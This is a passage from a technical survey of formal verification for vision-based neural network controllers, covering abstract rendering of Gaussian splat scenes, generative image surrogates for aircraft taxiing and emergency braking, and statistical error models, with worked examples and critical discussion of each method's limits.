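Here cᵢ is the colour of blob i, the sum runs over all blobs, and the product runs over the blobs in front of blob i. For example, suppose a bright blob with a = 0.6 and c = 1 is in front of a dark one with a = 0.5 and c = 0.2. The pixel's brightness is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.64. If the dark blob is in front, the brightness is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40.

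### Bounding the renderer

In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) compute a range for every pixel over a set of camera positions and angles. They treat the renderer like a network and pass linear bounds through its operations one by one. Additions, multiplications and exponentials are fairly easy to bound, but sorting the blobs and inverting Σ need special treatment.

Sorting is a problem because a camera movement can change which blob is nearer. In the example above, the true brightness is either 0.40 or 0.64. A verifier that bounds the sorted list allows either blob in each position, so it may count the bright blob twice, which gives an upper bound of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.90. With many blobs, the bound can rise to pure white.

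Li and colleagues replace the sorting with a comparison of every pair of blobs. Each blob now appears in the sum only once, and any blob that might be in front of it may or may not dim it. The bright blob contributes between 0.30 and 0.60, and the dark one between 0.04 and 0.10, so the total lies between 0.34 and 0.70. This range still allows for the impossible case where each blob is in front of the other, but it is much tighter. In a test with three blobs, the upper bound on a pixel's red value fell from 0.653 to 0.575, and the largest value they found by sampling was 0.574.

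When a blob is long and thin, small changes in Σ can cause large changes in its inverse. Inverting a 2 × 2 matrix requires dividing by its determinant, which is the difference between two products, and for a thin blob these products are almost equal. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, they are about 0.11 and 0.10. The entries of Σ vary by at most 1.2%, but the first entry of the inverse varies from 37.9 to 51.9. The exponential then turns this variation into a wide range of strengths.

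They avoid dividing by an uncertain determinant by starting from the exact inverse of a reference matrix X₀ in the middle of the range. For any other matrix X in the range, let D = (X₀ − X)X₀⁻¹. Then

X⁻¹ = X₀⁻¹ (I + D + D² + D³ + …)

where I is the identity matrix. This series involves only additions and multiplications. It converges if the norm of D (a measure of its size) is below 1, and the program divides the camera range further until this holds. It usually stops after D⁸ and adds a bound on the remaining terms. If the norm of D is 0.3, the rest of the series adds less than 0.00003 times the norm of X₀⁻¹. On a test matrix, this method gave bounds with a width of 0.70, compared with 1.22 for the standard formula and 0.66 for sampling.

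Thin blobs still caused loose bounds, so Li and colleagues retrained one scene with a penalty on thin blobs, which made the bounds much tighter. An engineer can therefore train the scene model to make verification easier, just as certified training does with a network.

### How loose are the bounds?

Li and colleagues measure looseness as the distance between a pixel's lowest and highest possible colours, averaged over the image. With red, green and blue each between 0 and 1, the distance can be at most √3, or 1.73, in which case the pixel could have any colour. The last column shows the same measure for randomly sampled camera positions, which is a lower limit on the true value:

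| Scene | Gaussians | Camera change up to | Pixels | Time | Proved gap | Sampled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | 113,368 | 2 m along one axis | 72 × 72 | 4 min | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Pine trees | 113,368 | 10 m along one axis | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| London | 144,336 | 1 cm and 0.001 radians | 48 × 48 | 2.4 min | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Airport | 878,217 | 0.5 m along every axis | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
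| Garden | 524,407 | 5 cm along one axis | 100 × 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | 2 mm along every axis | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Only the garden and tree stump scenes were built from photographs of real places; the others come from meshes and a simulator. In the garden, a 5 cm shift produced a gap of 1.10, which is too wide for most proofs about a network. The stump's bounds were tighter but covered only 2 mm of movement.

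Dividing the camera range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds. For the 10 m movement past the pine trees, using 200 pieces instead of 100 reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.41 but increased the run time from 48 to 82 minutes. The method was 2 to 14 times as fast as interval images on test scenes that both could handle, and it allows the camera to turn. However, its bounds were often looser than those from interval images for larger movements. When the camera moved by up to 3 cm in a London scene, the average gap was 0.32, compared with 0.14 for interval images.

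### Classifiers, pose estimators and flight controllers

Later in 2025, the same group published a second paper called *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), which connects abstract rendering to networks and also covers neural radiance fields (NeRFs). A NeRF is a network that computes the colour and opacity at any point in space, and the renderer blends these values along a line from the camera through each pixel. The points on each line have a fixed order, so the renderer doesn't need to sort them, and the bounds are usually tighter than for splats.

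The abstract gives an over-approximation error of up to 3%, which is hard to reconcile with the results. The average gap for a splat model of a toy bulldozer was 0.51, compared with 0.22 from sampling. The result for the photographed garden was better than in the first paper, with a gap of 0.53 for a movement of 0.5 m, compared with 0.34 from sampling.

In the first application, a camera circled an object while a standard classifier identified the object from the images. For the splat scenes, Ji and colleagues divided the circle into 62,832 pieces, each about 4 mm long at a distance of 40 m. They certified a piece if the classifier gave the right answer for every possible image taken from it. In the second application, the camera moved along a line while a network estimated its position relative to the object. The error had to stay within 20% of the true value.

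| Task | Object and model | Correct when sampled | Proved correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Aeroplane, splats | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 h |
| Classification | Car, splats | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 h |
| Classification | Truck, splats | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 h |
| Pose estimation | Aeroplane, splats | 52.4% | 23.3% | 6 h |
| Pose estimation | Truck, splats | 37.6% | 22.2% | 5.2 h |
| Pose estimation | Truck, NeRF | 75.1% | 70.0% | 0.9 h |

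For the aeroplane, the classifier made a mistake in at least 4% of the pieces, and another 21.5% remained unresolved. The pose estimator was often wrong even on sampled images, so better bounds alone wouldn't make it usable. The tolerance is also generous. If it is 20% of the distance, an estimate for the aeroplane 174 m away could be 35 m off and still count as correct.

Ji and colleagues also certified an object detector, with proved shares between 42.4% and 80.4%. The property required only that the detector output some box with enough confidence, so a box in the wrong place could satisfy it.

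None of these results covers a closed loop. Ji and colleagues describe their system as open loop and leave the certification of visual control to future work. The group has trained flight controllers in photorealistic simulators and tested them, but has not proved them safe. *FalconGym* (2025) reports 30 flights with a real drone whose controller had trained only in simulation. *Performance-Guided Refinement for Visual Aerial Navigation using Editable Gaussian Splatting* (Miao, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) continues this work in splat scenes.

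A closed-loop proof would also need a separate definition of a collision, because a soft blob, unlike a mesh, has no clear surface for the drone to touch.

### The model and the physical scene

AirVerif and CamVerif prove that a drone doesn't crash in a mesh, and abstract rendering proves bounds on what a camera can record in a splat scene or a NeRF. All three methods assume that the model matches the site. Ji and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations. Habeeb and colleagues defend the use of a model by citing an earlier experiment with an autonomous vehicle, in which 93.3% of the behaviours that were safe in simulation were also safe on a real track.

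Image-invariant regions depend heavily on the renderer. In a physical camera, a pixel that is partly trunk and partly sky records a mixture of the two. In the earlier example, the pixel would brighten gradually as the drone moved, reaching 125 at x = 5.4 cm, where the toy network would command "left". In the rendered scene, the pixel jumps from 50 to 200 without ever taking the value 125, so AirVerif could prove a drone safe that steers into a tree in reality. Sensor noise is also a problem, because two photographs from the same tripod are rarely identical. Engineers can allow for noise and mixed pixels by widening the ranges in an interval image, but they can't do this with a method that runs the network on a single image, because each pixel has one fixed value.

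Splat scenes look more realistic, but they contain reconstruction errors. *Robot-Aligned 3D Gaussian Splatting for Precise Reaching with Wrist-Camera VLA Policies* (2026) compares video from a camera on a robot's wrist with renderings of the same movement. The average correlation was 0.843, with small differences due to the reconstruction and the lighting. The images are similar overall, but this average doesn't limit the error in any one pixel. Correlation also ignores some errors, and would still be 1 if every pixel in the rendering were half as bright as in the video frame.

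The verified renderers simplify the scene further. Splat models normally let a blob's colour change with the viewing direction, which helps reproduce reflections. Ji and colleagues give each blob one fixed colour.

Abstract rendering can cover some differences between the model and the site by letting the scene vary too. Li and colleagues computed bounds for trees that could vary by 0.5 in red value, 1 m in position or 0.1 in opacity. An engineer could use this for a pallet that may stand anywhere within a marked area. But the chosen ranges have to contain the real scene, and every extra range loosens the bounds.

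Another approach is to measure the rendering error and widen each pixel's range by that amount. *Predictive Photometric Uncertainty in Gaussian Splatting for Novel View Synthesis* (2026) estimates the error for each pixel and viewpoint from the errors that remain after training. *QuantileGS* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which turns errors on held-out photographs into a range that contains a new error with a chosen probability. This probability holds only if the new views resemble the held-out ones. Even then, the ranges aren't guaranteed to contain every pixel. If each pixel of a 49 by 49 image has a 95% chance of falling within its range, an average of about 120 of the 2,401 pixels will fall outside, and a proof that assumes they are all inside doesn't apply to that image.

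## Replacing the camera with a learned image generator in aircraft taxiing

A splat scene contains hundreds of thousands of blobs, and a verifier has to bound how all of them overlap. A small neural network can avoid this by computing the image directly from the robot's state. Researchers call such a network a perception surrogate because it replaces the camera during verification. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) used one to prove that a vision controller keeps a taxiing aircraft on a runway.

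### The taxiing task

In the flight simulator X-Plane 11, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxis at 5 metres per second along one runway of Grant County International Airport. A camera on the right wing records the runway ahead. A program crops each image, converts it to greyscale and shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels while keeping the painted lines bright.

The state consists of the crosstrack position p, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the aircraft and the runway in degrees. A perception network estimates both from the 128 pixels, and a control law turns the estimates into a steering angle:

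φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

If the network estimates that the aircraft is 5 m from the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the steering angle is −3.7 degrees. The state then changes by

p ← p + vΔt sin θ,  θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

where v is the speed, Δt is the time step and L = 5 m is the distance between the front and back wheels. Since v/L is 1 per second, a steering angle of 3.7 degrees turns the aircraft by about 3.7 degrees per second. With perfect estimates, this law would bring an aircraft from the edge of the runway, 10 m from the centreline, to within about half a metre of the centreline in 16 seconds.

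Researchers working on this task had earlier found sequences of image noise that made the network steer the aircraft off the runway. Katz and colleagues note that such a search gives no guarantee and misses other kinds of variation, such as skid marks or changes in lighting. They wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway and that it moves towards the centre.

### Training the generator

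They trained the surrogate as a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks with opposing goals. The generator G computes an image from a state s and some random numbers z. The discriminator D receives an image and its state and estimates the probability that the image came from the simulator rather than the generator. Training adjusts the discriminator to reduce

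E[ log(1 − D(x, s)) ] + E[ log D(G(z, s), s) ]

where x is a simulator image. This loss is low when D is close to 1 for simulator images and close to 0 for generated ones. Training adjusts the generator to reduce

E[ log(1 − D(G(z, s), s)) ]

which is low when the discriminator mistakes generated images for simulator images.

The random numbers z are latent variables, extra inputs that account for differences between images from the same state. The state doesn't include the aircraft's distance along the runway, so the same p and θ can produce an image with a centreline dash in view or one with a gap. Without latent variables, the generator would have to produce one image for both cases, probably with a faint, blurred dash. Katz and colleagues used two latent variables, each between −1 and 1. Training determines what these variables change in the image, without anyone assigning them a meaning.

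The training set contained 10,000 simulator images, each from a random state up to 11 m from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. All came from a 200-metre stretch starting about 300 m down the runway.

The best image generators use convolutional layers, but most verification tools required plain layers with ReLUs or similar piecewise linear functions. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a convolutional generator, then trained a smaller network with four layers of 256 ReLUs to imitate it, a technique called distillation. They trained the small network to produce nearly the same image as the large one for the same state and latent variables, with a small added reward for images that the discriminator classified as real. Akinwande and colleagues report that this reduced the number of parameters from 2.76 million to 232,000.

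When the small network was trained directly against the discriminator, without the large network as a reference, it apparently learned to generate only images of the gaps between dashes. This common failure, called mode collapse, is dangerous for verification because a proof based on that generator would not cover images that show a dash.

The generator's output has the same format as the perception network's input, so the two can be joined into a single network. This network has only four inputs, p, θ and the two latent variables, so a verifier can split those instead of 128 pixels. Unlike the camera network in NNLander-VeriF, the generator doesn't need a formula for where the runway's edges appear. It is also smaller, with 1,024 ReLUs compared with 34,816, although its images have half as many pixels. Ladner and colleagues still include the joined network in the 2026 verification contest,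 where the task is to show that its output stays within a given margin of a piecewise linear approximation.

### From steering ranges to a proof

Katz and colleagues divided the state space into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. If the grid covers the same states as the training images, each cell is about 17 cm wide and spans 0.47 degrees. For each cell, the verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles the joined network can produce for any state in the cell and any values of the latent variables. It used linear bounds and kept splitting the ranges of the four inputs until the result was accurate to within 0.0001.

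In one cell, the position p ranges from 5.00 to 5.17 m and the heading θ from 0 to 0.47 degrees. If the steering angle lies between −4.5 and −3 degrees, then after one second the position lies between 5.00 and 5.21 m and the heading between about −4.5 and −2.5 degrees. The verifier marks every cell that overlaps this rectangle as a possible successor. Rounding up to whole cells makes the over-approximation a little looser.

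To find the safe cells, the program marks all cells more than 10 m from the centreline as failures. It then marks every cell that has a marked successor, and repeats this until there are no more to mark. From an unmarked cell, the aircraft can only move to other unmarked cells, so it stays on the runway however long it taxis.

The proof covers starting positions across the full width of the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. The inconclusive cells on the runway lie near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. For most of these starts, probably no controller could keep the aircraft on the runway. An aircraft 50 cm from the edge and pointing 10 degrees outwards would cross the edge in about 0.6 seconds.

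For the second property, Katz and colleagues started with all cells on the runway where the heading error was below 10 degrees and computed the reachable set step by step. After 16 seconds, the set had shrunk to a small region around the centreline and stopped changing, so the aircraft stays there. The control law would need about as long with perfect estimates, so the perception errors seem to add little delay. However, some aircraft leave the runway briefly before they converge, because the starting set includes aircraft at the very edge that point outwards.

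At first, the generator often produced images with artefacts when a latent variable was close to −1 or 1. Katz and colleagues therefore restricted both variables to the range from −0.8 to 0.8, which keeps 64% of the original square of latent values. This restriction is reasonable if a camera would never record the discarded images, but it also makes a proof easier because the generator produces fewer images. The researchers therefore had to check that the restricted generator could still produce the realistic images.

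### Measuring what the generator covers

They did this with a recall metric. For each training image x with state s, a verifier finds the closest image that the generator can produce for that state:

d(x) = min over z of ‖x − G(z, s)‖

The distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1, as does changing all 128 pixels by about 0.09 each. The recall at distance r is the fraction of training images with d(x) ≤ r. Restricting the latent variables didn't reduce recall significantly. The metric also correctly ranked the distilled generator above the one with mode collapse.

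The proof applies only to the generated images, not to images close to them, so high recall doesn't show that it covers the real camera. Suppose a real image is 0.5 from the nearest generated one, and the network's position estimate can change by as much as 3 m per unit of distance. The estimate for the real image could then differ by 1.5 m from any estimate covered by the proof. For the distilled generator, the training image farthest from its nearest generated image came from near the edge of the state space, and the angle of the runway's edge line was slightly off.

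A small pixel distance isn't necessary either. Geng and colleagues point out that a surrogate only has to match the camera in what the controller responds to. A difference in the colour of the grass may not affect steering, while an equally large difference in the position of a line could affect it a lot.

Another weakness is that Katz and colleagues measured recall on the images they had used to train the generator. Fresh images would be a fairer test, and the verifier could also allow for noise of size r around every generated image, a combination they leave for future work. Even then, the coverage would be statistical. If 10,000 fresh images were all within r of a generated image, one could be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of images from the same conditions are not. At one image per second, that is up to about one uncovered image per hour. The test also would not apply to other weather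 or times of day, which Katz and colleagues leave for later.

This early work used tiny images of a single stretch of runway. Akinwande and colleagues have since trained a surrogate that reproduces held-out taxiing images more faithfully, but they also have no formal guarantee that it matches the camera.

### A painted line with a gap in it

*Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) had already verified a perception network on generated images. The network estimates a car's distance to a lane marker in the driving simulator AirSim. The paper proves bounds on the estimate but doesn't model steering, so the results don't show where the car would go.

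In their first experiment, the generator had no latent variables and computed one image from the car's distance and angle to the marker. In the second, some training images had a gap of varying width in the marker, and the generator used a latent variable to reproduce it. The verifier tried to prove that the error stays below 25 cm in the first experiment and 50 cm in the second:

| Lane marker | Cells | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
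|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 400 | 218 | 56 | 126 |
| With a gap of varying width | 242 | 89 | 88 | 65 |

With the unbroken marker, the perception network failed mainly when the car was close to the marker and turned one way, or almost 3 m away and turned the other way. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so engineers can place the simulated car there, check whether the failure also occurs with the simulator's own image, and collect more training images at similar distances and angles.

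Serrano and colleagues used a solver that handles smooth functions as well as ReLUs, so they didn't need to distil the generator. But the first experiment took 208 hours, even though the grid had only 400 cells and the networks were very small.

The generator with the gap came from a conditional variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses each training image into a latent variable and a second network reconstructs the image from the state and that variable. Serrano and colleagues had to keep the first network small because otherwise the latent variable also carried information about the car's position, so changing the variable changed the view as well as the gap. The distance used as the correct answer would then no longer match the generated image.

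### Aircraft networks without an image generator

The alternative to a generator is to verify the network around individual photographs. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues did this in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, using the Venus verifier on an object detector from Boeing. The detector has about 100,000 neurons and takes colour images of 255 by 255 pixels. It classifies an object as a person or a vehicle, or reports it as something new.

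The local robustness tests used 20 correctly classified images, with a limit of two hours per image. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.0001, Venus proved all 20 robust, in an average of 42 minutes each. At 0.001, it proved 6 robust and found counterexamples for 2. At 0.01, it proved none robust and found counterexamples for 10, including an image of a vehicle that the detector reported as a new kind of object after the change. Venus reached the time limit on the remaining images.

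If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The proofs therefore cover only changes much smaller than the noise of a real camera, and they don't show what an aircraft would do with the detector's output.

Kouvaros and colleagues also examined a Boeing network that predicts whether a landing aircraft will collide with a vehicle on the ground. Its input is eight numbers giving the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and the vehicle. Every check with Venus took less than a second. Of 50 situations that ended in a collision, the network still predicted the collision in 48 under small changes to the inputs and in 45 under the largest changes tested. The network was most sensitive to the vehicle's speed.

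### Searching for failures in full-size images

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, also studied the taxiing task, but with a larger network that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. They used the simulator's images instead of a generator's and added the distance along the runway as a third state variable. They aimed to find all the states from which the aircraft eventually leaves the runway.

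For each state x, the value V(x) is the smallest distance to the runway's edge that the aircraft reaches on its path from x. Distances past the edge are negative, so the unsafe states are those with V(x) ≤ 0. A program computes V backwards in time on a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points. At each point, V is the smaller of the aircraft's current distance from the edge and the value at the state the aircraft reaches a moment later.

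Chakraborty and Bansal's method requires one image and one steering command for each of about a million grid points. Simulating a complete run from every point would also require a new image at each step. They estimate that this would take 67.5 days, while their method took about 6.5 hours.

The result is an approximation rather than a proof, because neighbouring grid points are 1.5 m apart along the runway and nothing limits how much the network's estimate can change between them. The method is more useful for guiding falsification, since engineers can start a simulation in each suspicious region and look at the images that lead to the failure. Chakraborty and Bansal also computed the unsafe states for a perfect perception network to separate failures caused by vision from those caused by physics.

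They found several vision failures:

- From some starting states 110 m along the runway, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with a patch in the colour of the runway, the aircraft taxied correctly. Random simulation needed an average of 145 runs to hit this failure once.
- At 9 p.m., the same marking was too dark to confuse the network. Further along the runway, however, the centreline was also too dark, and an aircraft that started near the left edge left the runway, although it taxied correctly from the same state in the morning.
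- Near either edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards, the image showed so little of the runway that the estimates became poor. The unsafe region was larger on the right, because the camera on the right wing has a narrower view of the runway from there.

The proof by Katz and colleagues is about a different network, so these failures don't contradict it, but they show what a generator can miss. Chakraborty and Bansal examined the stretch from 100 to 250 m, whereas the generator's training images begin at about 300 m. If both distances are measured from the same end of the runway, the training images included none from the place where the marking caused failures. The generator would still have had a high recall score, because that score depends only on the training images.

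The method also works indoors, where a site's fixed features can cause repeatable failures. Chakraborty and Bansal tested a wheeled robot in a simulator built from scans of real buildings. The robot's state has five variables, so the analysis required 24 million grid points and took about six and a half days. The robot tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow, through a glass door and into one particular wall. When the researchers changed that wall's colour to match another wall, the network produced a sensible route.

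### Replacing perception with measured error rates

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied TaxiNet, a 24-layer network from an experimental Boeing taxiing system. The network's input is an image of 360 by 200 pixels. They measured how often the network makes each kind of mistake instead of modelling the images.

They divided the aircraft's position into five classes, from far left to far right, and its heading into three. They then ran the network on 11,108 images with known states and counted the results in a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each estimated class. The heading results were:

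| True heading | Images | Estimated as left | Estimated as straight | Estimated as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The position estimates were worst far from the centreline. Of the 398 images in which the aircraft was far to the left, the network classified only 101 correctly and classified 152 as on the centreline. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the network had been trained mainly on runs that followed the centreline.

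They used these percentages as probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. At each step, the model draws an estimated position and heading at random according to the table. A simple controller then steers straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves to its next class. A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all paths that end in failure, defined as being more than 8 m from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course.

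An aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead needs no turn, but multiplying the model's probabilities gives a 27% chance that the controller turns it right and a 12% chance that it turns left. After a right turn, there is a 3.7% chance that the controller turns it right again, which takes the aircraft past the heading limit in this coarse model. The probability of failing this way within two steps is therefore about 1%.

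A run-time guard reduces the risk by checking the values of neurons in the network's late layers for patterns that tend to accompany large errors. About 82% of the images pass. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops the aircraft after a set number of failures in a row. When the calculation uses the error rates for images that pass, the probability in the example falls to about 0.4%. The model treats repeated images as independent, so the chance of three failures in a row is only 0.6%. In practice, two images taken moments apart look almost the same, so the aircraft would probably stop more often.

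The computation doesn't depend on the size of the network or the images, so checking 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop. The result is a probability of failure, not a proof that failure is impossible, and it holds only if the test images represent operating conditions. Mitra and colleagues note that models built from recorded data are therefore valid only within a narrow range of conditions. For example, a new lamp or a wet runway could change every percentage in the table.

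Even under the same conditions, the percentages are only estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but could do so for only four steps in two hours. They left out mistakes that never occurred in the data. For example, in those 398 images, the network never mistook an aircraft on the far left for one on the right of the centreline. The true rate of this mistake could still be as high as about 0.75%, and the mistake would make the controller steer towards the edge.

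## Scaling the method to emergency braking in a driving simulator

The taxiing aircraft made one steering decision per second, using images of only 128 pixels. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) applies the same approach to a car that has to brake for an obstacle. The car makes 20 decisions per second, and its colour images contain 24 times as many values as the taxiing images. The original way of computing reachable sets couldn't prove the car safe from even one starting state.

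### The braking task

In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approaches a stopped vehicle and must halt before hitting it. The state consists of the distance d to the vehicle in metres and the speed v in metres per second. A perception network estimates the distance from an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, converts this estimate and the measured speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1. The state then changes by

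d ← d − vΔt,  v ← v − (2.53 + 5.40u)Δt

where Δt is 0.05 seconds. The starting states cover distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, in a grid of 100 × 100 cells. Each cell is 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.

The car slows by 2.53 m/s², about a quarter of gravity, even when the controller doesn't brake. From 15 m/s it therefore stops within 45 m whatever the networks compute, compared with about 15 m under full braking. Under these formulas, the car is safe with any network in roughly 3,800 of the 10,000 cells. About 3,300 other cells contain starting states from which even full braking comes too late. The camera images can make a difference only in the remaining 2,900 or so.

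### Why step-by-step bounds grow loose

Each time a verifier repeats its one-step bound, as in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it can add slack in two ways.

Cai and colleagues call the overestimation within a single step one-step error. Suppose the speed lies between 10 and 10.3 m/s, and the controller brakes harder at higher speeds, with u rising steadily from 0.2 to 0.5. After one step, the speed lies between 9.82 and 10.04 m/s. A verifier that treats speed and u as separate ranges must also allow for the fastest car braking least and the slowest car braking most, so it computes a range from 9.74 to 10.12 m/s. The width of the true range has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.22 m/s, while the computed range has widened to 0.38 m/s.

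Multi-step error comes from rounding up to whole grid cells after each step. For example, a car in the cell with distances from 59.4 to 60 m and speeds up to 0.3 m/s stops within three steps even without braking, after moving less than 3 cm. But if it starts at 59.4 m, the first step may take it 1.5 cm into the next cell, with a speed of up to 0.17 m/s. The program then marks that whole cell, which extends to 58.8 m and again includes speeds up to 0.3 m/s. If this repeats often enough, the nearly stationary car appears to roll 60 m and hit the obstacle.

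Rounding does more harm here than in the taxiing task because the state changes much less between decisions, often by less than the size of a cell.

### Joining several steps into one network

To reduce one-step error, Cai and colleagues attached the dynamics to the image generator and controller as an additional layer, a step they call composition. The verifier can then account for a faster car braking harder, because it bounds the next state directly.

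To reduce multi-step error, they unrolled the loop by chaining several copies of this combined network. Each copy passes its computed state to the next, and the program rounds to whole cells only after the last copy. The program also has to check the intermediate steps for collisions, which it would otherwise miss. Each copy has its own latent variables because the image can change at every step.

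The table shows how many of the 10,000 cells they proved safe with greyscale images. They varied both the number of steps in the unrolled network and the number of decisions per second:

| Decisions per second | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Collision found | Unresolved after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 3,521 | 740 |
| 5 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 3,617 | 348 |

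(A table in their appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 decisions per second.)

The results depend mostly on how much time passes between roundings. With 0.1 seconds between roundings, the method verified 384 cells at 20 decisions per second (two steps) and 390 at 10 (one step). With 0.2 seconds, it verified 2,892 and 2,859. The height of the cells likely explains this. In three steps of 0.05 seconds the car slows by at least 0.38 m/s, so it must leave its original speed range, which spans 0.3 m/s. In one or two steps it may slow by less than 0.3 m/s, and rounding can then restore its original speed.

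Making decisions less often makes the proof easier, but the car performs slightly worse, with collisions in more cells. At the original 20 decisions per second, the method proved only 2,669 cells safe even with three steps, fewer than the roughly 3,800 cells from which the car would stop in time without braking.

Composition and unrolling also improved the taxiing result. Cai and colleagues found that the aircraft eventually stays within 661 cells using the original method, 383 using the one-step method and 240 using the two-step method. When they doubled the width and height of the cells, they could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway only with the two-step method.

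For the aircraft, they couldn't add the dynamics as a layer because the formula for its heading contains the tangent of the steering angle. The verifier's initial loose bounds on that angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. So they computed the network's outputs exactly, keeping track of how they depend on the inputs, and approximated the dynamics with a straight line plus an error term. The exact computation works only for ReLU networks up to a moderate size.

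*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) offers a more general solution. Its program encloses a nonlinear formula between linear bounds so that an ordinary network verifier can process it along with the controller. If the bounds are too loose, the program splits either the range of a state variable or an unstable neuron, which it can do at any step of the unrolled loop.

### Should a surrogate have latent variables?

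All of these braking proofs use a conditional GAN that generates images from the distance and four latent variables. Nobody can say which weather or lighting a particular range of the latent variables represents.

Cai and colleagues let each latent variable vary by only 0.01 in either direction. They describe these variables as having a standard normal distribution, under which all four would fall within that range about four times in a billion. If the generator was trained on values drawn from that distribution, the proof covers practically one image for each distance and almost none of the variation the generator learned.

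Geng and colleagues remove latent variables, so their surrogate computes one image from each state. They argue that engineers have to choose wide ranges for variables that have no physical meaning, which makes the verifier check far more images than the camera would record. They call their surrogate a deterministic world model. A world model is a network that learns to generate what a robot would observe.

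They train it to match the simulator's images, but some pixels count more than others. To find the important pixels, a program covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how much the controller's action changes. A second term in the loss penalises any difference between the action for the generated image and the action for the original:

loss = weighted image error + λ · (difference in action)²

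On MountainCar, a simulated car that has to climb a hill, adding the second term with λ = 0.1 reduced the action error from 0.248 to 0.018. Much larger values of λ made the images worse without improving the actions much. The surrogate then fits one controller rather than the camera, so it may be unreliable for a retrained controller.

Geng and colleagues compared this surrogate with a conditional GAN on a braking task and three standard control tasks. For each set of starting states, the verifier computed an interval for the robustness, which is the margin by which the system satisfies its property. In the braking task, robustness is the smaller of two distances, how close the car comes to the obstacle and how far inside the required 3.5 m it stops. The interval's average width was 1.83 m with the GAN and 0.48 m with the surrogate, which has no latent variables. Across the four tasks, the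 surrogate's intervals were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than the GAN's.

The GAN and the deterministic model differ in more than the latent variables. The GAN was trained against a discriminator, whereas the deterministic model was trained directly on pairs of states and images and also produced more accurate images. Fixing the GAN's latent variables at zero would have shown how much of the improvement comes from removing them.

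CartPole's unresolved share fell from 21.88% to 8.18% because of a better rule for splitting cells, not because latent variables were removed. Both figures use the deterministic model. Under the better rule, a program cuts the cell in half along each state variable in turn and simulates one run from the centre of each half. It then splits the cell along the variable for which the controller's actions differ most between the two runs. The cart's speed doesn't appear in the current image, but it affects where the cart will be in later images. The program split along speed in 34% of cases under this rule, compared with 6% under a rule based only on how close the pole comes to falling too far.

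The same method did much worse on braking when Geng and colleagues also varied the strength of the brakes and the car's deceleration without braking. After 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, it had left 55.55% of the starting region unresolved, although the region spanned only 2 m of distance and 0.4 m/s of speed.

A deterministic model produces only one image for each state, so it leaves out any differences between images taken from the same state. For example, the surrogate produces the same image at a given distance before and after sunset. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate may perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting.

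Akinwande and colleagues keep latent variables but give each one a physical meaning. Their stochastic world model for colour braking images has a single latent variable, the height of the sun above the horizon, from 0 to 90 degrees. The state determines a set of image features h, and the sun's height z then changes them by

h ← (1 + γ(z))h + β(z)

where γ and β are learned linear functions. Both have one value per channel, so they change brightness and colour across the whole image while the state determines the shapes. This keeps the model easy to verify, but it can probably reproduce a moving shadow only roughly, since a shadow changes which pixels are dark.

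A proof with this model covers every height of the sun, but not rain, fog, clouds or a different obstacle, unless engineers add these as variables and train on suitable images. The verifier also lets the sun's height change freely at each step, so the sun may be overhead in one image and on the horizon 50 milliseconds later. Including these impossible sequences loosens the bounds but doesn't invalidate the proof.

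Akinwande and colleagues measured how well the surrogates reproduce simulator images that they had kept out of the world models' training. In the table, pixel values run from 0 to 1. Structural similarity compares patterns of light and dark, and is 1 for identical images:

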